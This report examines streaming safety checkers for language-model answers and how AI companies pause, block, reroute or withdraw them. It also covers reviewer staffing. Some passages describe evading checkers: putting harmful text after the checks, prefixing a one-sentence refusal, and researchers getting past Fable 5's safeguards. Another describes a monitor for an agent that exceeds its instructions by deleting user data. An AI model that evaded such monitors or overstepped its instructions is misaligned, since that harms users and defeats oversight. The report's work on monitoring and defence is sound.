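1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *p* at 0.5%, 16 checks would stop 7.7% of harmless answers and 100 checks would stop 39%. The real figure should grow more slowly, because each check covers mostly the same text as the one before. Even so, *FreoStream* (2026) lists blocking sensitive but harmless content as one of two main weaknesses of streaming checkers. The other is weaker detection of jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

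On public tests, checkers do only slightly worse overall when they work with unfinished text. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares Qwen3Guard-Stream with Qwen3Guard-Gen, which reads the finished answer. The streaming version scores about two points lower on F1, a scale from 0 to 100 that combines the share of unsafe texts a checker catches with the share of its alarms that are right.

### Finding where the text becomes unsafe

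Qwen3Guard-Stream uses boundary detection, which means it looks for the first token at which the text becomes unsafe. To train it, the Qwen team needed thousands of answers with that token marked. People often disagree about the exact token, so the team used other models to place the marks.

For each prefix of an unsafe answer, several language models generate possible continuations. The prefix meets the first condition if Qwen3Guard-Gen classifies at least 85% of the completed answers as unsafe or controversial. The team chose 85% because it agreed well with human judgements in a pilot. The prefix meets the second condition if a larger model, instructed not to guess what comes next, classifies the prefix alone as unsafe. The boundary is the first token at which the prefix meets both conditions. Qwen3Guard-Stream is trained to label everything before the boundary safe and everything from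 it onwards unsafe.

The second condition is needed because some models will continue almost any opening in a harmful way if the question was harmful. Without it, the boundary could fall on a harmless word such as "First".

Even a perfect boundary detector can raise an alarm only after the first unsafe token has been generated, so Lenin and colleagues advise services that cannot tolerate any leak to hold back a short buffer of text. The buffer must be at least as long as the gap between the first unsafe token and the alarm.

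### Forecasting where the text is going

StreamGuard estimates how harmful the answer is likely to be once it is finished. Kavumba and colleagues define the value of a prefix as

*V*(*x*, *y*) = E[*O*(*x*, *y* + *continuation*)]

Here *x* is the user's prompt and *y* is the prefix, the part of the answer written so far. *O* is a judge's score for a completed answer, from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful. E is the average over the continuations that language models would plausibly write. A prefix has a value of 0.75 if its plausible completions have an average harm score of 0.75.

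Nobody can score every possible continuation, so Kavumba and colleagues use a sample. Four models each write four continuations of a prefix, Qwen3Guard scores the 16 finished answers, and StreamGuard learns to predict the average score. If 12 answers score 1 and four score 0, the average is 0.75. At the end of an answer there is nothing left to continue, so StreamGuard learns the label of the answer itself. The sampling happens only during training. In use, StreamGuard estimates the score directly from the prefix, so a check takes only milliseconds.

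The two approaches differ on an opening such as "To build a bomb, first you must", an example from Kavumba and colleagues. A boundary detector may label it safe because it contains no instruction yet. StreamGuard should give it a high score if most continuations would be harmful.

A forecast can therefore stop an answer before the harmful words exist, which protects the user even without a buffer. But it also stops answers because of what other models might have written next. The model that is actually answering may be more cautious than the four that generated the training continuations, and might have been about to refuse. The choice of those models affects the results. When Kavumba and colleagues used continuations from one small Llama model alone, StreamGuard was on time for 93.8% of unsafe answers, compared with 85.9% when they used one small Qwen model.

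### How often the alarm comes in time

Kavumba and colleagues also tried using the highest or lowest of the 16 scores instead of the average. The table compares these versions with Qwen3Guard-Stream, using the largest size of each checker. The first three columns come from the test on 813 unsafe answers, and the last from harmless answers that sound dangerous.

| Checker | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms |
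|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream (strict setting) | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard, average score | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| StreamGuard, highest score | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| StreamGuard, lowest score | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

When StreamGuard averages the scores of a prefix's possible continuations, it catches more unsafe answers than Qwen3Guard-Stream at almost the same rate of false alarms. Using the highest score instead treats each prefix as if its worst continuation were the likely one. This catches another 2.5% of unsafe answers on time, but it also stops another 2.3% of harmless ones. Most services would be worse off as a result, because they handle far more harmless answers than unsafe ones.

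An alarm counts as "on time" if it comes by the end of the sentence marked as unsafe, so it protects the user only if the software is still holding that sentence. Holding a whole sentence adds little delay. A 20-word sentence is about 27 tokens, which a model writing 80 tokens per second produces in about a third of a second. SentGuard's buffer would not always hold the whole sentence, because its chunks also end at commas, and it could release the first half before StreamGuard raised the alarm.

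The test is also easier than it may seem. In 91% of the answers, the marked sentence is the first one, so the test barely measures how well a checker handles answers that begin well and turn harmful later. The Qwen team, which built the test, also left out answers on which the annotators disagreed, which are likely the hardest for a checker to judge. On 569 samples that included the model's reasoning and its answer, Qwen3Guard-Stream detected the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in only about 67% of cases. The team attributes the difficulty to the informal, unstructured way models reason.

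### Judging the question instead of the answer

If most unsafe answers in the training data are unsafe from the start, a checker can score well just by learning which questions sound dangerous, without reading the answer.

Lenin and colleagues found that nearly 98% of the unsafe answers in the training data for the first version of HaloGuard were unsafe from the first token. To test what the checker had learned, they wrote 332 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt, but one turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. The checker stopped the harmful answer and passed the safe one in only 13.9% of pairs. It stopped both answers in 45.8% of pairs and neither in 40.4%.

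HaloGuard never stopped the safe answer in a pair while letting the harmful one through. A checker that read the answers but judged them badly would have made that mistake in some pairs, so this is good evidence that HaloGuard was judging the prompt. On the harmful answers, its first alarm typically came 40 tokens before the harm began. Such an alarm would be on time under Kavumba and colleagues' test, because it came before the unsafe sentence ended.

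To correct the fault, Lenin and colleagues wrote about 106,000 more training answers, again pairing safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt. They then averaged the weights of the original checker and a copy trained on the new answers. False alarms on six public tests fell from 1,465 to 912. The released checker still stops 14.3% of harmless answers across those tests and misses 19.5% of harmful ones.

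The averaging also undid part of the correction. In an earlier round of this work, the averaged checker caught 47.6% of the answers that turned harmful partway, while the corrected copy alone caught 72.6%. The averaged checker did better on the public tests, with an F1 of 81.0 against 76.3, so a company that chose by public score would pick the checker that misses more than half of these answers.

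Dangerous questions do not reliably lead to dangerous answers. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) put about 6,000 prompts to seven models in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*. More than half of the prompts were labeled "malicious", but only 3.66% of the answers were harmful. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful answer from at least one model, only 18 drew one from all seven.

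The early part of an answer helps a checker judge whether the answer is harmful. Mishra and colleagues trained five checkers on complete answers and then tested them on the beginnings of answers. They measured how well each checker separated the few harmful answers from the rest, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best, a version of Meta's Llama Guard, scored about 0.05 from the prompt alone, 0.78 with the first 30% of the answer and 0.885 with all of it. With the first 30%, the five checkers achieved roughly 85% to 95% of their scores on complete answers.

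*PGuard* (2026), a paper from Alibaba on a checker that reads the model's internal signals, reports even earlier alarms. Of the unsafe answers PGuard detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of the text. This figure excludes the unsafe answers it missed. Given HaloGuard's results, it is also hard to know how many of the early alarms were triggered by the question rather than the answer.

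Even if most alarms come early, a service could not safely stop checking after the first third of an answer. Mishra and colleagues point out that an attacker who knew when the checks happen could try to get the model to start with something harmless and put the harmful part after the checks. Lenin and colleagues could evade an earlier version of their checker by adding a one-sentence refusal to the start of a harmful answer.

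### SentGuard's results on five tests

Yu and colleagues report that SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two chunks, or about 15 words, and stopped 7.41% of harmless ones. Both figures are plain averages of five tests whose results vary a good deal.

| Test | Unsafe answers caught within two chunks | Harmless answers stopped |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 83.5% | 7.9% |
| Safe-RLHF | 98.3% | 15.2% |
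| XSTest | 92.3% | 4.6% |
| WildGuardTest | 88.7% | 4.5% |
| StreamSafe | 89.8% | about 4.8% (worked out from the average) |

On Safe-RLHF, SentGuard caught almost every unsafe answer but also stopped about one in seven harmless ones. Results vary partly because the tests' makers drew the line between safe and unsafe in different places. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 errors by one version of HaloGuard and attributed 19.4% to wrong labels in the tests and 18.1% to disagreements about policy, with some errors in both groups. A longer delay would not settle these cases, because people who have read the whole answer still disagree about them.

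When Yu and colleagues trained SentGuard only on complete answers, it caught 61.3% of the unsafe answers in WildGuardTest within two chunks. Adding unfinished answers to the training raised this to 88.7%.

Yu and colleagues' results also show that a longer buffer could stop more unsafe answers before users see any of them. On BeaverTails, SentGuard caught 76.3% of unsafe answers at the first chunk, 83.5% by the second, 89.7% by the fourth and 93.2% by the sixth. Holding each answer until the sixth check would keep all of that 93.2% from users. At 80 tokens per second and ten tokens per chunk, the first words would appear after about 0.79 seconds instead of 0.16. The longer hold would not add false alarms, because Yu and colleagues already count a harmless answer as stopped if any check flags it. But later chunks bring smaller gains, and each adds an eighth of a second to the wait.

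### How many of the stops would be right

Suppose again, purely as an assumption, that one answer in 1,000 is unsafe. With SentGuard's average rates, the checker would stop about 905 of the 1,000 unsafe answers in every million, and about 74,000 of the 999,000 safe ones. Only about one stop in 83 would be right, compared with one in fifty at StreamGuard's rates. In general, if a share *p* of answers is unsafe, and the checker stops a share *s* of the unsafe answers and a share *f* of the safe ones, then the share of its stops that are right is

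*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When unsafe answers are rare, *f* affects this result far more than *s* does. Catching all 1,000 unsafe answers instead of 905 would hardly change the result, but halving the false alarms would almost double it.

The value of *f* depends heavily on what people ask, and the 7.41% figure comes from safety tests, not everyday use. *PGuard* also gives false-alarm rates for more ordinary text. Qwen3Guard-Stream stopped 0.12% of answers in Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and 1.94% in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. In the example, the checker would stop about 1,200 safe answers at the Alpaca rate and about 19,400 at the WildChat rate. If it also caught 92.1% of the unsafe answers, as it did in the test on 813 answers, 43% of its stops would be correct at the Alpaca rate but only 4.5% at the WildChat rate.

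The share of stops that are correct also depends on the share of answers that are unsafe. If 3.66% of answers were harmful, as in Mishra and colleagues' collection, nearly a third of SentGuard's stops would be correct. The same checker's stops are therefore more often correct on a service that attracts many attackers than on one that mostly helps with homework.

Setting a checker to react early can make false alarms much more common. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a test in which a checker called ResponseGuard read answers one sentence at a time. It interrupted 95% of harmful answers and withheld 87.7% of the harmful text, but it also interrupted 28.5% of harmless answers. In the example of a million answers, about 285,000 people would lose a harmless answer partway through.

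A second, slower checker can remove many false alarms without delaying every answer. In one of PGuard's tests, the fast checker flagged 0.215% of the Alpaca answers. A second model that reasons before it decides reviewed only those, and the system then blocked 0.056% of the total. Software could hold the flagged answers for a few seconds while the rest went straight through. The second model cannot catch anything the first one missed, because it receives only flagged answers.

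### Faults that the words do not show

These tests mostly concern harm that a careful reader could recognise from the conversation, such as instructions for making a weapon. Some of this harm comes late in an answer. For example, the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) warns that a harmful medical recommendation may follow a clinically sound opening. A buffer can still catch a late fault if the checker recognises it when it arrives.

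Other faults look like correct text, even to a checker that has the whole answer. If a chatbot writes "The last ferry leaves at 22:40", nothing in the sentence shows whether the time is right. A checker would have to pick out the claim, find the current timetable and compare the two. That might take several seconds for one claim, and a travel plan may contain dozens. For a claim about history or medicine, the checker might have to read several sources that disagree.

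Errors in computer code can be just as hard to see. Suppose a model writes a function that finds the date a year from now by adding one to the year. It works on every day except 29 February, when it produces a date that does not exist. The line looks ordinary, and a checker that reads it in a 36-millisecond window has little reason to stop it. Running the code would be a better check, but that usually has to wait until the model has finished writing it. Even then, the test finds the error only if it includes a leap day.

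Some advice is good for most people but dangerous for a few. Ibuprofen is a common remedy for back pain, but it can cause serious bleeding in someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin. If the user takes warfarin but has not mentioned it, neither the model nor the checker would know, and holding the answer for an hour would not change that. The model would have to ask what other medicines the user takes before recommending anything.

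## How AI companies pause, block and withdraw answers

AI companies' checks look mostly for harm that is visible in the conversation, because no checker can detect a dangerous drug interaction, for example, if the user never mentioned the drug. In 2026, some of the strictest checks cover help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons. When one of these checks flags a problem, the user may see the answer pause and resume, arrive late, stop partway, come from a different model, or disappear from the screen.

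### A pause in the middle of an answer

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on the risks and safeguards of a family of three models, describes a way to pause an answer while the model is writing it. The pause applies to the two more capable models, Sol and Terra, but not to the cheapest, Luna.

To produce each token, a model computes large sets of numbers called activations. OpenAI's activation classifiers search these numbers for patterns suggesting that the model may be about to write something harmful. If they find one, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. If it is, the system blocks the answer. Otherwise, it resumes sending text.

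Suppose a student asks how manufacturers make live vaccines, and the answer turns to growing the virus. The classifiers might flag that and pause the answer. The second check would find ordinary textbook material, so the student would only have to wait for the check to finish. ChatGPT may show a notice during the wait. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, the notice does not by itself mean the company thinks the user has broken its rules.

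A radio station delays every caller, whereas OpenAI's pause delays only the answers that look suspicious. If the classifiers flag a share *q* of answers and the second check takes *s* seconds, the average added wait is *q* × *s* seconds. With made-up figures of 1% and five seconds, the average is 0.05 seconds per answer, compared with five seconds if every answer had to wait for the second check.

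The drawback of this saving is that the user has already received any text sent before the pause. Answers that the classifiers do not flag also go out without a pause. Because activation patterns differ between models, OpenAI has to retrain and retune the classifiers for each one.

### First the topic, then the danger

OpenAI also scans messages in every conversation with all three models, using two tiers of checks. A fast classifier checks only whether the content concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner determines where the answer falls in a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For example, a question about growing bacteria might reach the safety reasoner.

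The extra tier matters because harmful answers are rare. Before releasing Sol, OpenAI had it rewrite the last answer in a sample of real ChatGPT conversations. From the results, OpenAI estimated that about 70 answers in 100,000 would contain forbidden sexual content and about nine forbidden harassment. At nine in 100,000, if a checker had Qwen3Guard-Stream's rates from the WildChat example, only about one in 250 of its stops would be correct. A company can tolerate that many mistaken alarms if each one only sends the answer to a better judge.

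OpenAI tested the two tiers together on a deliberately hard set of examples, including conversations its investigators had picked out and borderline cases from real use. The table shows recall, the share of high-risk examples that the system flagged.

| Subject | From the prompt | From the answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

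If all three columns cover the same examples, checking both the prompt and the answer helps much more in biology than in cybersecurity. In biology, the two checks together miss 5.2% of cases, about half the rate from checking the answer alone. In cybersecurity, adding the prompt lowers the miss rate only from 20.2% to 19.4%, whereas it would have fallen to about 5% if the two checks failed independently. Both checks evidently miss the same cases, so a third check of the same kind would probably add little.

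These figures probably overstate the misses in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose difficult examples. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, still found ways past the safeguards and expects further testing to find more. OpenAI is less worried about a single answer getting past them, because it expects serious misuse to require many answers.

Recall also doesn't measure false alarms. OpenAI estimates that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and acknowledges that they hinder some harmless users. Those users can retry the prompt on a less capable model.

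Computer security professionals lose the most, because they often need to do what an attacker does, such as writing a small program to prove that a flaw is real. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, a stronger model released in September, completed 2.4% of such tasks with its normal protections and 92% under a programme for vetted defenders. The normal protections include the model's own refusals, so the checkers don't account for the whole gap. But proving who they are helps this group far more than a few more seconds of inspection could.

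### Pausing an agent that is already at work

Astra has the same pause and two tiers. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which followed later in September, use the safeguards that OpenAI built for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna.

Astra often works as an agent, carrying out tasks by running programs and changing files. OpenAI added a monitor that checks Astra's reasoning, its actions and the conversation for signs that Astra is exceeding its instructions, for example by deleting data that the user wanted to keep. If the monitor finds something serious, it can automatically pause or end the conversation.

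The monitor runs alongside the agent and doesn't hold each action for checking. OpenAI warns that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes. A pause may save the remaining files, but it cannot restore those the agent has already deleted. For some requests from programmers, the system has no lasting label linking one step of a conversation to the next, so it can send an alert but cannot pause the work.

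OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says users should expect some mistaken interruptions, including in long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user may be able to review the action and let the task continue. Elsewhere, the task stops. Someone who leaves an agent to tidy a large code library overnight could find in the morning that a false alarm paused it at 1am and the work is unfinished.

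### Holding every answer for a suspected user

OpenAI can also delay answers to specific users who may be breaking its rules. Under what it calls "delayed streaming responses", these users no longer see text as the model writes it. OpenAI holds the answer while it runs additional checks, and starts streaming it only if it passes. The user sees none of an answer that fails.

Waiting for the full text closes the exposure window and gives the checker much more to read than a single chunk, but it also makes the user wait much longer. Suppose a 1,000-token answer takes 1.3 seconds to start, ten seconds to write at 100 tokens per second, and 0.2 seconds to check. The first words then appear after 11.5 seconds instead of 1.3. OpenAI advises programmers to show a loading symbol so that the app does not seem broken.

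To act against one user, OpenAI has to know which requests come from that user. An app with thousands of users normally sends all their questions through one company account, so OpenAI asks the app's programmers to attach a "safety identifier", a code that stays the same for each user but does not reveal who they are. Without it, OpenAI may have to act against the whole company. The code does not carry over between OpenAI's programming interfaces, so the programmers have to supply it to each one.

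OpenAI describes the delay as an early, mild measure. If it becomes highly confident that someone has broken the rules, it blocks that person's identifier completely, and it currently has no way to unblock one. A delay is a sensible step before a block because a wrongly suspected user still gets answers. But an earlier question about toxins may make that user wait longer for an unrelated answer, such as a recipe. The delay also does nothing to stop an attacker's first attempt. A blocked user may open another account, and OpenAI asks app makers to prevent this.

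A radio station could do something similar by giving a longer delay to callers who have sworn before. It has less reason to, because everyone in the audience hears the same programme and a delay of a few seconds barely affects them.

### Breaking off and switching models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Its classifiers check each request and can stop an answer before it begins or partway through. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the company began stopping streamed answers with the Claude 4 models, but when an answer from Fable 5 is stopped, another model usually answers instead.

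By default, the app sends the blocked request to one of Anthropic's Opus models, which are less capable. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, when Fable 5 or its successor, Fable 5.1, is blocked, Opus 5 handles questions about biology and chemistry, and Opus 4.8 handles those about attacking computers. A notice explains the switch, and a label shows which model answered. The conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back to Fable. If the original question is still in the conversation, Fable may be blocked again at the next message.

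The classifiers also scan material the user did not write, such as web pages, files and the app's memory of earlier conversations. Someone who asks for a summary of a long security report could set off the cybersecurity check with a page they have never read. Editing the question might not help, because the report would still contain that page.

Replacing the answer makes a false alarm much less harmful. A person who asks why a snake bite lowers blood pressure may get a slightly weaker explanation, but still gets one. Opus has its own checks, however, and may also refuse. Users can turn off the automatic switch. If they do, a blocked request pauses the conversation until they edit the message or pick another model.

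Programmers who build on Claude have to set up the switch to a second model themselves and decide what to do with a partly finished answer. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* advises them to discard it. AWS, which offers Fable 5 through its own service, also lets the second model continue from the point where Fable stopped. The reader then doesn't have to start again, but the text that led up to the block stays on the screen, and if the classifier was right, that may be the text that most needed removing.

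When an answer is blocked partway through, Anthropic still charges for the prompt and the text Fable wrote before the block, and charges separately for the Opus answer. If a programmer sends a 2,000-token prompt and the block comes after 500 tokens of output, the bill covers 2,500 tokens at Fable's rates plus everything Opus uses, minus a credit because Opus has to process the conversation again.

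As of September 2026, when a classifier blocks a request before Fable writes anything, Anthropic charges for it if the classifier covers biology, building advanced language models, or distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs. It does not charge for cybersecurity blocks. The company wants to make repeated probing of its safeguards expensive, and it charges in the categories where its false-alarm rates are lowest. This implies that its cybersecurity classifiers still raise false alarms more often.

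### Fable's false alarms

Some of Fable's false alarms were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as what it calls a safety margin. An attacker who finds a small gap in the classifier is then likely to get through only with requests in this margin. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

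Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. This let people use the new model sooner for other tasks, such as spreadsheets, while Opus answered the blocked questions, including ones about blood tests.

Anthropic had to apologise within days for a different decision, which was to use safeguards that users could not see for one group of requests outside biology and cybersecurity. In a statement that the blogger Willison (2026) reproduced on 11 June, the company explained that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because attackers can probe them, while it could aim invisible ones more narrowly and cause few false alarms. It called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make every such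 switch visible.

Unlike a radio listener who misses a few seconds of talk, someone who relies on an AI's answer needs to know that a safeguard has intervened. Otherwise they may blame their own question for a poor result, and they cannot report the mistake or try another model. Visible blocks also give attackers more information they can use, so Anthropic accepted a real drawback when it switched to them.

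On 12 June the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had got past the model's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, so it suspended the model for everyone. It then found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. Even so, it trained a new classifier that blocks the researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. It restored access on 1 July.

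Anthropic was under the same kind of pressure as a station that fears a fine. The government reacted when the safeguards missed something, but no comparable authority was going to suspend the model because the safeguards made it hard for a programmer to fix a website.

In August Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. Its staff rewrote the rules for what to block, describing harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In the company's tests, this cut biology-related switches to Opus by about 85%. The figure does not measure how many of the remaining switches were mistakes. The classifier still blocked virology, toxicology and the design of molecules, and Anthropic still considered Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research.

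Anthropic's earlier research suggests that checking answers does not have to cause this many false alarms. In 2025 the company reported that its Constitutional Classifiers, trained on written rules of this kind, refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and used 23.7% more computing. A successor described in January 2026 refused 0.05% of ordinary requests. It ran a light check on every exchange and a heavier one only on suspicious exchanges, which took about a fortieth of the computing needed to run the heavier check on everything. Those systems covered a narrower range of subjects than Fable's do. Much of the frustration with Fable therefore came from how much Anthropic chose to block, which a longer delay would not have changed.

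The practice has since spread to cheaper models. Anthropic's list of models with classifiers that can decline a request includes Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, as well as its Opus and Fable models.

OpenAI also stops some answers partway through. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that most business customers who send suspicious requests risk temporarily losing access. If a customer has an agreement that OpenAI will not retain its data, the company also acts on individual requests and can interrupt a streamed answer with an error, probably because it has less to review afterwards.

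### When the customer chooses the delay

Many businesses rent a model through a cloud service and build their own chatbot on it. The cloud service runs the filter, but the business often decides whether users see text before or after the check.

Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes two modes for OpenAI models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, much like those of AWS. By default, Azure checks each chunk before releasing it. With the "asynchronous filter", it sends each token immediately and checks afterwards. Microsoft guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters of the offending text.

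A thousand characters is about 250 tokens, or 190 words, which a model writing 80 tokens per second produces in about three seconds. Microsoft illustrates the problem with a request for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". The service sends the words as the model writes them, until the filter recognises protected material and stops the stream. The text under review at that point is 991 characters long, enough for a good part of the song.

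The software that displays the answer has to handle any text that is flagged after it has appeared. Azure's reports include the position up to which it has finished checking, so a programmer could show only the text before that point, but this would restore the buffer that the asynchronous filter removed. The programmer could instead show unchecked text in grey and turn it black once it has passed, which would at least warn the reader that it might change.

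Microsoft recommends its default setting for chatbots that serve the public in regulated industries, and the asynchronous filter for uses such as internal programming tools and creative writing. Customers that choose the asynchronous filter also take on more legal risk, because Microsoft's promise to defend them against certain copyright claims may not cover text that the filter flags after it has gone out.

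Some programmers may give up the buffer for reasons unrelated to safety. *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for the popular programming toolkit AI SDK, addresses the complaint that text from Azure arrives slowly "and in big chunks". It suggests a fix reported by users, which is to switch to the asynchronous filter so that text appears before it is checked. The page also suggests a function that smooths the display. This would keep the protection, because the function spreads out text that has already passed the filter.

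In streaming mode, OpenAI's checking software finishes checking the user's prompt first, then checks the answer while the text is appearing. It can therefore block a dangerous question before the user sees any of the answer. If an innocent question gets a bad answer, the user will see some of it before the software can block it.

Microsoft, AWS and OpenAI make the safer mode the default, but NVIDIA's software shows text before checking it unless the programmer changes the setting. Many programmers never change a default, so the default probably affects more users than the advice about which mode suits which business. People who use the finished chatbot usually can't tell which mode it uses.

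### Withdrawing text the user has seen

With the asynchronous filter, the bad text is already on the screen when the warning arrives. The app can then withdraw the text by deleting it, much as the BBC removed the BAFTA recording from iPlayer. Withdrawal only limits how long the words stay available, whereas a broadcast delay keeps the audience from receiving them.

Deleting text after it appears can still help, because models write much faster than people read. If a reader takes in four words a second and the app deletes a passage after three seconds, the reader may have read about 12 of its 190 words. For someone who would rather not see a description of a suicide, a quick withdrawal prevents most of the harm, unless the worst words come first. It does little against someone who wants the material, because they can record the screen or save the text as it arrives.

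Microsoft's Bing chatbot gave an early example of a withdrawn answer in February 2023. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist for *The New York Times*, asked it to imagine the destructive things a darker version of itself might do. It began a list that included hacking into computers and spreading misinformation. Then a general statement that it could not discuss the subject replaced the message. Microsoft had tried to protect one user from the list, but Roose had read enough to describe it in his newspaper, where far more people learned what it contained.

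The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek also withdrew political answers that users had already begun to see. In January 2025 *The Guardian* reported that a user in Mexico had asked the app whether free speech was a legitimate right in China. The app displayed its reasoning at some length before the text disappeared and a suggestion to talk about mathematics, coding or logic replaced it. If DeepSeek had held the answer until its check ended, he would have seen only a refusal, and not the answer or the attempt to hide it.

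Withdrawal also works only if the company can still reach the text. Once a program has emailed an answer, deleting it from the chat window does not recall the email. Speech is even harder to withdraw, although OpenAI designed the safeguards for its GPT-Live-1 voice models to be on par with those for text.

### What each practice costs the user

The table compares these practices. "Unchecked text" means text that reaches the user before the check that could have stopped it has finished. None of the practices stops a fault that the checker misses.

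| Practice | Unchecked text the user may see | Added wait | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause on suspicion (OpenAI) | Whatever appeared before the pause | None for most answers; the length of the second check for the rest | A short wait, or a lost answer if the second check is also wrong |
| Whole answer held for a suspected user (OpenAI) | None | The additional checks, and the writing time if they need the full text | A slow answer, or none |
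| Break off and switch models (Anthropic) | Whatever appeared before the block | None until the block, then the time for a new answer | A weaker model's answer, and often a charge for the unfinished one |
| Buffered chunks (Microsoft's default, AWS's synchronous mode) | None | The time to fill and check each chunk | An answer that breaks off |
| Text first, check alongside (Microsoft's asynchronous filter) | About 1,000 characters | None | An answer that breaks off, sometimes with text removed |
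| Withdrawal (Bing in 2023, DeepSeek) | Everything the app later deletes | None | The loss of an answer the user was already reading |

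## Whether people can review the held answers

A radio station can have a person check everything it broadcasts because one operator protects the whole audience. If an operator listens to a two-hour programme with a million listeners, the work comes to about seven thousandths of a second per listener. A chat service writes a separate answer for each user, so a reviewer who spends 20 seconds on an answer protects one reader, which is nearly 2,800 times as much work per person.

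A reviewer also needs about as long to read an answer as the user does. To check every answer, a service would need roughly as many reviewers at any moment as it has users reading.

### How many reviewers a chat service would need

By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, or 29,000 a second, according to *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University summary of research by Harvard, Duke and OpenAI. If each message gets one answer, each review takes 20 seconds and reviewers work eight-hour shifts without a break, one reviewer can check 1,440 answers a day. Reviewing every answer would take about 1.74 million reviewers on duty every day.

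The real number would be higher. Giving everyone two days off a week raises it to 2.4 million. ChatGPT has also grown since that count, from about 700 million weekly users to more than a billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Twenty seconds is only enough to read about 80 words, and a 750-word answer takes more than three minutes to read, even without checking its claims.

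Reading one answer in a thousand would take only about 1,740 reviewers, or 694 per billion answers. A company could use this random sample to estimate how often its model goes wrong, but 999 of every 1,000 bad answers would still reach users without review.

Reviewers can find many more unsafe answers if software chooses what they read. The table assumes 2.5 billion answers a day, of which one in 1,000 is unsafe. The last two rows use Qwen3Guard-Stream's catch rate and its false-alarm rates for real conversations (1.94%) and everyday instructions (0.12%).

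| What people read | Answers a day | Reviewers | Unsafe answers that a person sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer | 2.5 billion | 1.74 million | 100% |
| A random one in 1,000 | 2.5 million | 1,740 | 0.1% |
| Flagged answers, at 1.94% false alarms | 51 million | 35,000 | 92.1% |
| Flagged answers, at 0.12% false alarms | 5.3 million | 3,700 | 92.1% |

The number of reviewers in the last two rows depends mostly on false alarms. A second automated check, like the one OpenAI uses, could remove many of them before a person had to read them.

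### Why held answers queue

Reviewers need idle time, or answers pile up. In the standard model of a single queue, answers arrive at random moments and each review takes a random length of time. If a review takes *S* seconds on average and the reviewer is busy for a share *u* of the time, the average time from an answer's arrival to its release is

*S* / (1 − *u*)

For a reviewer who averages 20 seconds per answer and is busy 90% of the time, that is 200 seconds. An answer arrives about every 22 seconds, so the reviewer would finish each one before the next arrived if answers came at regular intervals and all took equally long. But sometimes five arrive within a minute, and the reviewer cannot use an earlier quiet minute to review them in advance. On average, nine answers are ahead of a new one, including the one under review. Those take 180 seconds, and the new answer's own review takes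 another 20.

If the reviewer is busy 50% of the time, the average falls to 40 seconds. To reduce it to 25 seconds, the reviewer would have to be idle 80% of the time.

Sharing a queue greatly shortens the wait. Ten reviewers who are each busy 90% of the time release an answer about 33 seconds after it arrives, on average, because it waits only when all ten are occupied. With thousands of reviewers, the queue almost disappears, leaving the 20 seconds of reading. Long queues are therefore mainly a problem for small services, such as a clinic with one nurse on duty at night.

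The model also assumes steady demand. If answers arrive 10% faster than one reviewer can handle them, about 18 are unreviewed after an hour, and the last of them waits six minutes.

### Doctors who approve AI drafts

A patient who writes to a clinic about a rash usually expects to wait hours for a reply, so a few minutes of review add little to the wait. Some American health systems have software that drafts replies to such messages. A clinician can then send, edit or ignore the draft.

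Health professionals don't use most of the replies that AI drafts for them to send to patients. At a large health system in New York, 75 professionals used 19.4% of the drafts, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). The software also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that never got a reply, which gave staff more to read without benefiting patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, found that clinicians in live pilots had to edit nearly all the drafts they used and did not consistently save time.

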